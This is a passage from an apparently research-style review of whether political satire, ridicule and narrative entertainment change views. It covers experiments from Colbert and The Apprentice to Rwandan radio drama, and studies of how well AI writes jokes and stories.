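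These findings look inconsistent with the experiments by Droog and Burgers, in which amusement raised agreement. One possible reason is that they measured discounting separately, so their estimate of amusement's effect leaves out the persuasion lost when people don't take the message seriously. Another is that laughing at a person may make that person seem harmless, whereas a joke about student debt has no person who could benefit in that way.

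Measuring people's physical responses as well as their answers has not settled whether satire persuades more. *Cognitive, emotional and excitative responses to satirical news* (2023) compared laboratory participants who watched three satirical news videos with others who watched three regular ones on the same topics. Satire affected viewers' thoughts, feelings and physical arousal, but only positive emotions in turn influenced their attitudes. Those emotions influenced attitudes in two opposite directions, so satire and regular news had about the same overall effect.

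### Mocking a person

The best evidence that satire can be more effective than serious criticism comes from experiments on reputations by two psychologists, Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025) describes the work. They had expected that humour might either soften criticism or make it more damaging. In their experiments, which had more than 4,000 participants by DW's count, it made criticism more damaging.

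In the first experiment, more than 1,300 people each watched a YouTube video about one of twenty well-known men. Half saw a parody, and half saw direct criticism. For example, the parody of the American football player Tom Brady mocked a scandal over deflated balls, and the direct criticism of him came from a press conference about the same scandal. Viewers rated the two kinds of video as equally critical, but rated the men's reputations lower after the parodies.

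Using twenty targets is a strength, because one unusually good joke cannot produce the result alone. But the videos differed in many ways besides humour. A parody is usually better edited than a press conference, and it may include accusations that nobody made seriously.

In the next, more tightly controlled experiment, nearly 300 people saw a photograph of José Mourinho, a football manager known for losing jobs. The photograph had no headline, a critical headline about his employment record, or a satirical headline about the same thing. The satirical headline damaged his reputation most. Jazaieri and Rucker got the same result with a female celebrity and with an invented person, about whom participants could have had no prior opinion.

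Jazaieri and Rucker's explanation is that ridicule dehumanises its target. In a version of the experiment with 185 participants, those who saw the satirical headline rated Mourinho as less capable of intention, complex thought and emotion than those who saw the critical one did. They also analysed the comments under the YouTube videos and found fewer humanising words under the parodies.

Another experiment also supported this explanation by trying to undo the damage. The researchers showed 477 people either a satirical or a directly critical clip about Kevin Burns, a former head of the e-cigarette company Juul. Some then imagined a pleasant, relaxed conversation with Burns, while others imagined an outdoor scene. Satire hurt Burns more than criticism did among people who imagined the scene, but the two clips did equal harm among those who imagined the conversation. Flattering soft fakes,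 which show a politician singing or playing with children, might work in a similar way, but these experiments did not test that.

Most of the targets were athletes, entertainers and executives. Few viewers have any reason to defend Mourinho, but a Democrat who sees Governor Hochul mocked has a party to defend. Research on political targets is mixed. Kellogg Insight mentions one study in which viewers of political comedy thought better of the US Congress than viewers of traditional coverage did, and another in which Tina Fey's impersonation of Sarah Palin, the 2008 Republican vice-presidential candidate, lowered her approval. Palin is a person and Congress is an institution, so the difference fits the evidence that satire works best on individual targets.

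Harshness may matter as well. Scholars call light-hearted satire Horatian and acerbic satire Juvenalian. Droog and Burgers cite research in which people took Horatian satire less seriously, which made it less persuasive. In their own study, they compared similes, such as the one about herpes, with exaggerations, such as the one about heaven. They thought similes might seem more urgent and so be harder to dismiss, but found no consistent difference.

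### Whom the audience thinks the joke is on

Two viewers can find a joke equally funny and disagree about its target. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, showed this with *The Colbert Report*, a programme in which Stephen Colbert played a blustering conservative commentator and almost never broke character. In one interview about global warming, Colbert asked what a person could do to help "that will in no way inconvenience me". A liberal viewer can hear this as a parody of selfish conservatives, while a conservative viewer can hear a dig at activists who demand sacrifices.

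The researchers had 332 students watch a three-minute clip in which Colbert argues with Amy Goodman, the host of the left-wing news programme *Democracy Now!*, about journalists who travelled with American troops in Iraq. Colbert introduces Goodman as a "super liberal lefty" and declares that conservatives are right and liberals wrong. Liberals and conservatives found Colbert equally funny, but the more conservative the students were, the more they believed that Colbert only pretended to be joking and meant what his character said about liberals.

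Many news reports took this to mean that conservatives did not realise Colbert was joking. LaMarre corrected them in WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, explaining that conservatives understood Colbert was parodying a conservative but thought the parody's real purpose was to expose liberal thinking.

Political ideology explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in whether students thought Colbert meant what he said, after accounting for sex, race, age, income, party and viewing habits. It explained about 2 per cent of the variation in whether they thought he was a conservative. About 95 per cent of the students watched the show at least sometimes, so unfamiliarity with the character cannot explain much of the disagreement. Only 14 per cent called themselves Republicans, so the sample included few strong conservatives.

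LaMarre and colleagues argue that satire this ambiguous polarises people, since each side hears the comedian agreeing with it. Their experiment cannot establish this, because everyone saw the same clip and there was no comparison group to show whether opinions changed. Students' own views on journalists travelling with troops were closely correlated with the views they attributed to Colbert. Colbert may have influenced them, but people also tend to assume that a comedian they like shares their opinions.

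In the American sitcom *All in the Family*, the writers intended the bigoted father, Archie Bunker, as a negative example. LaMarre and colleagues describe a 1974 study in which viewers who shared Bunker's politics thought he made legitimate points.

This kind of misreading depends on a deadpan performer whose real views are unclear. When a campaign posts a video mocking its opponent, viewers know which side it supports. An AI image of a president in a crown is more like Colbert's act. Supporters may see a joke about critics who fear a tyrant, while opponents may see an admission that those critics are right. Reposting adds to the ambiguity because the image may reach people with no hint of who made it or why.

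### How long the damage lasts

A clip that lowers trust in politicians is of little use to a campaign if the effect wears off before polling day. In *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians*, Mendiburo-Seguel, Vargas and Rubio (2017) measured the same people's trust repeatedly to see how quickly the effect faded. They randomly assigned 158 Chilean students to watch one of three videos, and analysed the answers of 94 after excluding people who had not watched properly or had ignored the instructions. One group saw a stand-up routine of more than twelve minutes in which the comedian Edo Caroe called politicians stupid and corrupt. Another saw Caroe joke about non-political subjects such as family life. The third saw a serious video in which the journalist Tomás Mosciatti attacked politicians across the spectrum.

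The students rated their trust in politicians from 0 to 100 before the video, straight afterwards and a week later.

| Video | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy about politicians | 30.2 | 23.6 | 29.1 |
| Comedy about other subjects | 28.8 | 30.8 | 28.8 |
| Serious criticism of politicians | 30.2 | 23.3 | 28.6 |

The comedy and the serious criticism lowered trust by similar amounts, 6.7 and 6.9 points. Both effects had almost disappeared after a week. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either video, but there was no sign of one in the results.

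The students also reported thinking about the political comedy at least as much as about the serious video (69 and 63 out of 100), and much more than about the non-political comedy (46). Mendiburo-Seguel and colleagues had predicted that the effects of political humour would fade because people would think less about it. The effects did fade, but the students' ratings did not support that explanation.

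If there had been a sleeper effect, trust would have fallen further over the week, but it didn't. Walter and colleagues also found no support for a humour sleeper effect across a much larger body of research. The main evidence for the effect is therefore a single experiment by Nabi and colleagues that used Chris Rock's material.

Campaigns rarely post only one joke, so Mendiburo-Seguel and colleagues ran a second experiment with repeated exposure. They sent students two items a day over WhatsApp for a week. Each student received cartoons criticising politicians, non-political cartoons or political headlines. Among those who got the political cartoons, trust was 29.0 before the experiment, 29.2 at the end of the week and 29.9 a week later. Trust barely changed in the other groups either.

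Of these experiments, this one is closest to the way people receive political memes, but it is weak evidence that memes have no effect. Of the 347 students who began, 146 finished, and the researchers calculated that they had little power to detect an effect. None of the cartoons showed an identifiable politician, the kind of target on which satire seems to work best. The students' trust was also so low at the start that cartoons about politicians in general may have added nothing to what they already believed.

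### Permission to be prejudiced

A joke might change what people feel free to say or do without changing their opinions. *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (Ford and Ferguson, 2004) proposed this as "prejudiced norm theory", which concerns humour that belittles a person or group. According to the theory, a joke invites listeners to drop their usual seriousness, and if they go along with it, they accept for the moment that contempt for its target is nothing to worry about. Prejudiced listeners take this as a sign that they can relax their self-control. The joke should make little difference to people without the prejudice, because they have none to restrain.

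In The Conversation's *Q*, Ford summarises experiments that fit the theory. Men with more hostile attitudes to women were more tolerant of sexual harassment at work after hearing sexist jokes than after hearing neutral jokes. In another study, such men recommended deeper cuts to a women's organisation at their university. These outcomes are closer to action than a rating of a politician is, and an ordinary opinion poll would probably not detect them.

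*The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* (2019) reports two studies in Chile that tested where this effect stops. People in Santiago thought prejudice against gay men was becoming unacceptable in their society, while prejudice against politicians was completely acceptable. Jokes about gay men made prejudice against them seem more acceptable than serious insults did. The jokes also made prejudice seem more acceptable against other groups in a similar position that they hadn't mentioned. Jokes about politicians had no such effect, because people already considered prejudice against politicians acceptable.

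Evidence is mixed on whether disparaging jokes change what people think of their targets. *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of health cartoons, cites work by Olson and colleagues in which hearing such jokes did not alter people's attitudes or stereotypes. It also cites work by Maio and colleagues in which telling the jokes strengthened the teller's negative stereotypes, but not the teller's attitudes. By contrast, Mendiburo-Seguel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged lawyers more harshly after reading jokes about them. These results are compatible if jokes mostly affect what people will tolerate or express, and only sometimes what they think of the target.

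The danger of political satire would then depend on what a clip mocks its target for. Making a governor look incompetent doesn't license prejudice, but ridiculing the governor for being a woman, or for belonging to a religious minority, could make people who already resent that group feel freer to express it. It could also affect how they treat people who have nothing to do with politics. The effects found in research on joke-telling may also reach more people, since image generators let anyone make a mocking picture in seconds instead of only seeing those made by others.

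### From human comedians to AI clips

People wrote or performed the satire in all of these experiments. This may not matter much for written jokes. Neither Trevor Noah nor Lester Holt wrote the transcripts that Droog and Burgers tested, and readers could not have known if a language model had written the same words. In all four experiments that allowed the comparison, the serious message scored within about three points on the 100-point scale whether it was attributed to Noah or Holt. An AI clip with no famous host might therefore lose little persuasive effect, at least with a serious message on an issue. The host could matter more for a joke about a person, which viewers may tie more closely to whoever tells it.

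The gap is wider with video. Viewers of Tina Fey's impression of Sarah Palin could see that a comedian was playing a part. A deep roast can ridicule a politician using their own face and voice, and can put them in the body of an animal or a baby. If Jazaieri and Rucker are right about dehumanisation, a deep roast should do more damage than an impersonation. But it might also look so absurd that viewers dismiss it faster. Experiments with human performers cannot show which prediction is right.

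People in experiments also watch what the researcher gives them, while people online mostly watch what their friends share and platforms recommend. Much of the audience for a campaign's satire therefore already agrees with it. Boukes and colleagues found that amusement softened opinions of the target most among viewers who already agreed with the satire. But Mendiburo-Seguel and colleagues suggest that people who seek out political humour could keep the effect longer, because they see such humour repeatedly.

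Because people choose what to watch, satire can also persuade more people than serious criticism without being more persuasive per viewer. Suppose that a joke and a plain attack each lower an opponent's support by 1 percentage point among the people who watch to the end, and that 300,000 people finish the joke while 100,000 finish the attack. The opponent would then lose 3,000 supporters to the joke and 1,000 to the attack. Experiments that require everyone to watch cannot detect this advantage. If the effect on viewers fades within a week, as it did among the Chilean students, a campaign would have to release its clips close to the vote or keep making new ones.

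## Do stories and entertainment programmes change political views?

Stories change what people think in experiments, but the size of the change depends heavily on what researchers compare them with. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled experiments that compared people who received a story with people who did not. Receiving a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it, 0.19 with matching attitudes, 0.17 with intentions and 0.23 with behaviour, although the behaviour figure came from only five studies. The correlation for attitudes is equivalent to about 0.39 standard deviations, well above the 0.24 that Walter and colleagues found for humour and attitudes.

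This comparison overstates how much the story form itself persuades, because it also counts the effect of the information in the story. Suppose a drama about a woman whose cancer is caught early raises support for screening by 0.39 standard deviations. The drama also teaches viewers that screening catches cancer early. If a leaflet stating that fact would have raised support by 0.26, the plot and characters added only 0.13.

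The leaflet numbers are invented, but 0.13 is roughly what researchers find when they make the fairer comparison. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Stories had a significant effect in audio and video but not in print.

Statistics may even do better than stories on some outcomes. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, also found that stories raised intentions, along with people's sense of risk. A campaign might prefer to change intentions, since it needs people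 to vote and not merely to agree. But intending to get a vaccine or save water is very different from intending to abandon one's party.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the largest analysis so far, covered 77 experiments on film, television and audio drama, with 24,380 participants. Stories moved people by 0.236 standard deviations on average compared with no message or an unrelated one. Dramas made to teach something had about the same effect (0.233) as ordinary entertainment such as *The Hunger Games* (0.241).

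For an everyday audience, 0.236 is probably too high. The average was 0.322 in laboratories but 0.112 in field experiments, where conditions are closer to normal life, and the plausible range for the field figure includes zero. Rahmani and colleagues' scoring may also have raised the average. When it was unclear which way a story should push people, they counted only the size of the effect, so chance movements in opposite directions would add up instead of cancelling out.

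Only 14 of the experiments compared a story with a plain message containing the same information. The story's advantage was 0.231, but the plausible range ran from −0.133 to 0.595, so it could be large or absent. The estimate is also doubtful because it is almost as big as the effect of a story compared with nothing, which would imply that plain messages have almost no effect.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that compared the effects of stories and non-story messages immediately afterwards and again 1 to 180 days later. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, though they had no significant advantage on beliefs at either time. Oschatz and Marker concluded that the advantage of stories lasts.

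A gap can last even while the effects themselves fade, and Rahmani and colleagues report that effects declined in almost all the studies that measured them both early and late. The gap also seems to shrink. Oschatz and Marker estimated that it fell by 0.002 standard deviations per day of delay, which they called close to zero, but over a month that adds up to about 0.06, a good part of the original advantage.

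They also tested whether absorption in the story explained the advantage, as most theories of narrative persuasion predict. Absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of the initial advantage of 0.14, although few studies had measured it. All but two of the 14 studies were about health, where viewers rarely hear from a political party that the story is wrong.

### Dramas that ran for months or years

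Entertainment-education gives stories a better chance of changing views than a single viewing in a laboratory does. In Rwanda, radio had helped to incite the 1994 genocide, which killed more than a tenth of the population and three-quarters of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera to promote reconciliation. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) describes a year-long field experiment on it.

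The soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), is about two neighbouring communities that fall out when land runs short and the government favours one of them. One community attacks the other, and people die or flee. The communities plainly parallel Hutus and Tutsis, but the scriptwriters could not mention ethnicity because the authorities would have censored it. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

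Paluck compared people who listened to *New Dawn* with a control group who listened to a soap opera about health. Both groups heard a drama, so any difference between them came from what the story was about. After a year, the *New Dawn* listeners had different ideas about how Rwandans behave and ought to behave, on matters such as marrying across group lines and dissenting openly. Their behaviour had also changed, for example in how much they cooperated with one another, but their personal beliefs had hardly changed.

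The producers had mainly hoped to change beliefs. They had characters explain the intended lessons, including a wise man who tells community leaders where violence comes from. Slater and Rouner's theory predicts that such lectures would revive listeners' objections, but Paluck did not vary the amount of lecturing, so this is only a possible explanation.

Ordinary entertainment seems to have changed how many children people in Brazil had. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas that the television network Globo reached at different times. Globo's soap operas showed families much smaller than those of most viewers. Women in areas with a Globo signal had fewer children, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. Nobody assigned the signal at random, so the result depends on birth rates in the areas that got it early not already changing differently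 from those elsewhere. The researchers found evidence that the soap operas, rather than television in general, made the difference.

A randomised trial in Nigeria gives firmer evidence that a drama can change behaviour. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco Olvera (2019) showed young people either *MTV Shuga*, a drama about relationships and HIV, or a series with no educational message. About eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers were twice as likely to get tested for HIV. Sexually transmitted infections also fell among women. The effects were larger for viewers who felt more involved in the story, although the researchers could not assign involvement at random.

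### Believing something, or believing that others do

In Rwanda, the drama changed people's perceived norms, meaning their beliefs about what others do or approve of, more than it changed their own convictions. A change in perceived norms can change behaviour even when convictions stay the same. For example, a Rwandan who still distrusts the other group may attend a mixed wedding because everybody else now seems to accept such marriages.

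Other experiments do not show the same pattern. In the analysis by Rahmani and colleagues, stories moved personal beliefs by 0.316 standard deviations and attitudes by 0.276, but perceived norms by only 0.058, which could easily be due to chance. Just eight studies measured norms, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. The Nigerian trial also tested norms by giving some *Shuga* viewers extra messages about what their peers thought. These viewers changed no more than those who only watched the drama.

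Rwanda may differ because, as Paluck notes, Rwandans usually listen to the radio in groups. The results suggested that discussion and emotion played some part in the change. A person who hears neighbours sympathise with the young couple learns what the neighbours think as well as what the characters do. Someone who watches a clip alone on a phone gets less of this, though likes and comments could supply some of it.

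Political entertainment could work the same way. A voter might still approve of a mayor but come to think that everybody else finds the mayor ridiculous, and so stop defending the mayor at work. That belief could be wrong, since a campaign can make a view look common by producing a lot of content that expresses it.

Stories also seem better at changing particular attitudes than general outlooks. Rahmani and colleagues found few dramas that shifted people's broad values, but opinions did change on the issue the story was about. A serial about a family that can't pay its electricity bill might therefore affect views on energy prices without making viewers more conservative.

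### Entertainment and politics

Most American research on television and politics has been about the news. In *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility*, Eunji Kim studied programmes that few viewers would call political, such as *Shark Tank* and *America's Got Talent*, in which ordinary people work hard and win money, a contract or fame. Kim asked whether watching them makes Americans more likely to believe that anyone who works hard can get ahead.

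In the experiments, people watched a clip of less than five minutes. One clip showed a deaf singer whose performance earned her a place in the next round, and another showed two young entrepreneurs winning investment for chewable coffee pouches. A comparison group watched a reality show about a woman whose dog learns to behave, which has a happy ending but no financial reward. Kim tested 763 people online and 203 in a converted truck, which she drove to farmers' markets and summer festivals.

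The clips raised belief in economic mobility by 5.5 percentage points online and 6.8 points in the truck. These increases are substantial, given that Republicans and Democrats in the truck's comparison group were about 11 points apart. Online, the clips raised the belief by 15 points among Republicans but only about 1 point among Democrats. In the truck, where the sample was small, the effect did not differ reliably between the parties. Since Republicans were already more inclined to credit success to hard work, the clips may have mostly strengthened a view that people already held.

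Kim also surveyed 3,004 Americans. Those who regularly watched six or more such shows were 4 points more likely to believe in upward mobility than those who watched none, after she controlled for income, party, other viewing and many other factors. Oddly, years of heavy viewing went with a smaller difference than a single short clip produced. Much of the clip's effect may have worn off soon afterwards, or people who never watch these shows may have absorbed the same message elsewhere. A reviewer praised Kim's later book on the subject in *Eunji Kim's book The American Mirage* (2025) but felt that she overstates the case at times.

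Kim and Patterson (2024), in *The American Viewer*, examined whether *The Apprentice* affected how people voted. For 11 years the programme presented Donald Trump as a decisive and successful boss, and it averaged about 20 million viewers in its first year. Kim and Patterson argue that viewers formed a parasocial tie with Trump, a one-sided bond in which people feel they know somebody they have only seen on a screen.

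Trump's supporters might have been more likely to watch *The Apprentice*, so Kim and Patterson needed a source of viewing that had nothing to do with Trump. In the early 2000s, many people left the television on the same channel when a programme ended. *The Apprentice* followed the popular sitcoms *Joey* and *Will & Grace*, so it gained extra viewers in counties where the sitcoms did well. The researchers used the sitcoms' ratings to estimate how much of the viewing was accidental, then compared that estimate with the votes cast more than a decade later.

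An increase of one standard deviation in the ratings of *The Apprentice* raised Trump's share of a county's vote in the 2016 Republican primary by about 1 percentage point. It had no detectable effect in the general election. The researchers think this is because primary voters choose among candidates of the same party and must rely on something else, such as familiarity, while most people in a general election follow the party label.

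Kim and Patterson also checked whether the sitcoms' viewers differed in some way that made them vote for Trump. In July 2005, when *Will & Grace* was showing in *The Apprentice*'s slot, its ratings did not predict support for Trump, which is reassuring. Their check on candidates in the 2012 Republican primary is less convincing. They contrast an estimate of 0.239 for Trump with estimates of 0.002 or less for the others. But the margins of error also differ by a factor of about a hundred, which suggests that one set of vote shares runs from 0 to 100 and the other from 0 to 1. If so, the estimate for Mitt Romney was about 0.2 points, close to Trump's, though it was not statistically significant.

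A survey of 916 white voters shortly before the 2016 election supports the idea that viewers of The Apprentice formed a personal bond with Trump. Among his supporters, 58 per cent of those who had always watched the show gave his background or personality as a reason for supporting him, against 34 per cent of those who had never watched. Regular viewers were also less bothered by the recording in which he boasted of groping women. But only 40 people in the survey had watched every season, and supporters may have exaggerated how much they used to watch.

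In the 1980s Silvio Berlusconi's television company, Mediaset, spread unevenly across Italy, offering soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows but no news until 1991. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places that received it early with places that received it late, using differences in signal strength caused by hills and other accidents of geography. In their 2017 working paper, early access raised the vote share of Berlusconi's party by about 1 percentage point in 1994, when he first stood for office. The effect lasted for five elections. It was close to 10 points among people who first had access before the age of 10 or at 55 or older.

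Hardly any of the effect of Berlusconi's entertainment television on voters came from political messages. He had no plans to enter politics until the early 1990s, so the earlier programmes could not have been promoting him as a candidate. People who had watched as children scored lower as adults on literacy and numeracy tests and were less interested in politics, and Berlusconi's simple language appealed to such voters. Older viewers became attached to the channels and went on to watch their news, which favoured him. In 2013 the places that had received the channels early leaned instead towards the Five Star Movement, a populist party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo. The programmes seem to have made viewers receptive to a style of politician more than to Berlusconi himself.

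### What AI-made entertainment could copy

People often attribute these successes to four conditions: many hours of viewing, well-loved characters, a trusted producer and a free choice to watch. Not every success met all four, and the evidence varies by condition. An AI-made serial could meet more of them than a half-minute clip.

| Condition | Evidence that it matters | Half-minute AI clip | AI-made serial |
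|---|---|---|---|
| Many hours | *New Dawn* ran for a year and *The Apprentice* for 11, but Kim's clips took under five minutes | Only through repetition | Yes, if people keep watching |
| Loved characters | *Shuga* worked better on involved viewers | Only by borrowing someone already famous | Possible with a recurring cast |
| Trusted producer | No direct test; *The Apprentice* and Mediaset did not look political | Unlikely when a campaign posts it | Depends on who is visibly behind it |
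| Free choice | Viewers chose Mediaset and *The Apprentice*, but most experiments assigned the viewing | Partly, since a feed may play it unasked | Yes |

Kim's clips had an immediate effect without hours of viewing. But they drew on shows that many Americans already knew, and they showed a person struggling and being rewarded in less than five minutes. Blakeman's 43-second drug advert has two familiar politicians and almost no plot. It could remind people of something they already think about Hochul, but it has little time to make them care about a character. Longer messages also did more to change behaviour in the environmental studies that Choi and colleagues analysed.

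A campaign can make up some of the viewing time by posting many clips. If the clips share characters and a continuing plot, they are effectively a serial, which AI makes cheap to produce. Thirty unconnected jokes would not give viewers the same reason to come back, although they could keep a subject in people's minds. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies of whether stories make an issue seem more important. The average effect was 0.163 standard deviations, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

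A bigger obstacle is that campaign entertainment usually carries a candidate's name and appears in the middle of an argument with the other side. People who watched *The Apprentice* saw a business contest, and Mediaset's audience saw quiz shows, so neither had much reason to be on guard. Kim and Patterson stress that viewers of such programmes see no opposing message at the time. A campaign could hide its part in a serial, but it would then be using deception as well as a story, and could be exposed.

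Trust is harder to assess, because none of these studies showed people the same programme under different producers' names. LaBenevolencija used Rwandan writers, proverbs and songs, which may have helped listeners see the characters as people like themselves. An AI system can imitate local speech and customs, but a mistake in either would make the drama seem like the work of outsiders.

Reality television presents itself as real, so viewers of *The Apprentice* could treat what they saw of Trump as evidence about him. An obvious soft fake, such as an AI-made picture of a candidate rescuing children, gives no such evidence because viewers know the rescue never happened. It might still make the candidate more familiar, which could matter in a primary or a local race where voters know little about anyone on the ballot.

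The condition that AI entertainment meets most easily, and possibly the one that matters most, is that people freely choose whether to watch. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract large and varied audiences, including people who would avoid a political message. They could not test this, because none of the experiments that compared stories with plain messages also let people decide whether to watch. Viewers tend to say that they enjoy stories more than plain messages. But people who dislike a party can skip its cartoon as easily as its speech, so a partisan series may lose the viewers it most needs to persuade.

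The remaining constraint is time. *The Apprentice* began 12 years before Trump won the presidency, and Mediaset had been on the air for more than a decade before Berlusconi stood for office. A campaign that starts a serial in the summer before an election has a few months to reach viewers. A government or a permanent party organisation can keep a serial running between elections, when there is less opposing advertising and viewers are less alert to politics.

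## Can AI write jokes and stories that hold an audience?

AI language models can write captions and short stories that readers enjoy about as much as those written by ordinary people. It is much less certain that they can match professional comedians, ridicule a politician well or keep viewers coming back to a serial. Most experiments have tested single jokes and stories on topics unrelated to party politics.

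### Is AI humour funny?

Early models were poor at jokes. Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, mixed 60 jokes that people had posted on Reddit with 20 from GPT-2, a model released in 2019. On a scale from 0 to 5, 43 participants rated the human jokes 2.6 on average and GPT-2's 1.4. Participants also guessed where each joke came from. They attributed the funniest jokes to people and the weakest to the machine, including many that people had written.

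Four years later the gap had closed, at least against amateurs. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) gave online participants a familiar meme picture and up to five minutes to think of captions about work, food or sports. Some worked alone and others had a chatbot to help. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write captions on its own. Another 98 people then rated 150 memes of each kind on humor, creativity and how likely they would be to share them.

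GPT-4o's memes scored highest on average on all three ratings, although their lead over the chatbot-assisted group's memes on sharing could have been due to chance. The chatbot helped people think of more ideas with less effort, but their memes were no better than those of people working alone.

Most of GPT-4o's advantage came from memes about work. When Wu and colleagues analysed each topic separately, the three kinds of meme differed reliably on work but not on food or sports. With only 50 memes of each kind per topic, they could have missed a smaller advantage on food or sports. GPT-4o may also have had more good examples of work memes to learn from, because office life is a common subject of online humour. It would have fewer examples to draw on for a campaign joke about this week's utility bills.

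People, however, made most of the four funniest memes. This is weak evidence, because each meme received only about 11 ratings and luck could have decided the order. But it matters for politics because campaigns pick their best jokes to post. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 in 20 of a staff writer's captions is good enough to post and only 1 in 100 of a model's. A writer who produces 20 captions in an hour gets one good one, while a model that produces 1,000 gets ten, though somebody still has to recognise them. In the meme study, people with a chatbot had more ideas to choose from but did no better, though fewer than half of them consulted it more than once.

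*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) tested models on oogiri, a Japanese comedy game where players improvise funny answers to a prompt. Human judges rated the models' answers below middling human ones. Language models acting as judges rated AI answers at least as highly as the best human ones.

That result makes it hard to interpret comedy rankings that rely on AI judges. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used an AI judge to rank nine models. Two different judging models produced nearly the same order, and on difficult pairs of jokes people agreed with the AI judges about as often as with one another. The ranking may therefore be a fair guide to which model is funniest, but it includes no human comedians. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) used 20 human raters to compare seven ways of getting AI to caption cartoons. The best method scored just above 3 out of 5, where 3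 meant "moderately funny".

Researchers have also begun to test comedy in video. *COMIC* (Hong, Curless and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns pictures, voices and short descriptions of characters into a sketch of one to two minutes. Several AI agents, with roles loosely based on those in a production studio, write competing scripts. Other models, tuned to the tastes of YouTube viewers, pick the winners, and the system then generates the video and sound. Human raters scored the sketches above those of other AI systems. This shows that software can take a comic idea from script to finished video, which is most of what a deep roast requires, but not how the sketches would compare with those of a professional comedy show.

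Political satire is harder because it has to attack somebody. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes AI humour as mostly "safe", consisting of wordplay, gentle satire and jokes about shared experiences. But models can be harsher when asked for satire. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) examined satirical headlines by three older models and classed between 78 and 89 per cent of them as toxic. Some of that is unavoidable, since mockery is rude. For two of the models, headlines that people found funny were more often toxic and reliant on stereotypes than unfunny ones. A campaign that selects AI jokes purely for laughs could therefore drift towards disparaging ones, which can make prejudiced listeners feel freer to act on their prejudice.

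### Do AI stories absorb readers?

Chu and Liu (2024) made the first careful comparison in *Can AI tell good stories*. In three experiments, they tested GPT-4's stories against human-written ones from earlier social science research and public campaigns. Readers became about as absorbed in the AI stories as in the human ones in two experiments, and less absorbed in the other. They raised fewer objections to the AI stories in two experiments and about as many in the other.

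In the first and third experiments, readers objected less to the AI stories without being more absorbed in them, which doesn't fit neatly with the theory that stories lower resistance by absorbing people. Chu and Liu suggest that the model's fluent, logical prose made its stories seem true to life, while its lack of lived experience and creativity may have limited its storytelling. If so, readers might resist AI stories less because they find less in them jarring, even when the stories are not especially gripping.

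Expert and general readers also differ in their tastes. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by expert writers with passages that AI models wrote from a prompt. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers chose the AI passages for quality in 50 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, though they hardly agreed with one another. Most voters are general readers, so literary critics' low opinion of AI prose may matter little to a campaign, although readers can prefer a passage without being absorbed in it.

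### Stories about the reader's own life

The most detailed recent evidence concerns stories people write with AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people imagine how a policy problem would affect them personally. A participant first answers questions about their life, such as what they do on a Friday afternoon. One AI agent uses the answers to write an opening scene, a second predicts what would happen to the participant, and a third arranges the events into a plot. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, a fourth agent suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

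The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. Participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. The second, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disabled navigation, phones and card payments. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and the other, a placebo group, used the same writing system on an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity.

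The table gives the advantage of the personalised stories in standard deviations. "Closeness" means how much the issue felt like part of the participant's own life.

| Outcome | Science funding, against expert story | Science funding, against placebo | Satellites, against expert story | Satellites, against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.54 | 0.67 |
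| Absorption | 0.10 (could be chance) | Not compared | 0.38 | Not compared |

Ashkinaze and colleagues did not compare absorption with the placebo group's, because being absorbed in a story about a celebrity has no clear bearing on views about satellites.

The absorption results depended heavily on the competing story. In the science experiment, the expert story was about a girl whose doctors cured her cancer with a new treatment. Readers rated its emotional effect at 4.6 out of 7, against 4.0 for the personalised stories. In the satellite experiment, the competing story was a scenario from a NATO workshop, which scored 3.7, against 4.1 for the personalised stories. The personalised stories were about equally moving both times, and were more absorbing than a briefing document but not clearly more absorbing than a good human story about a sick child.

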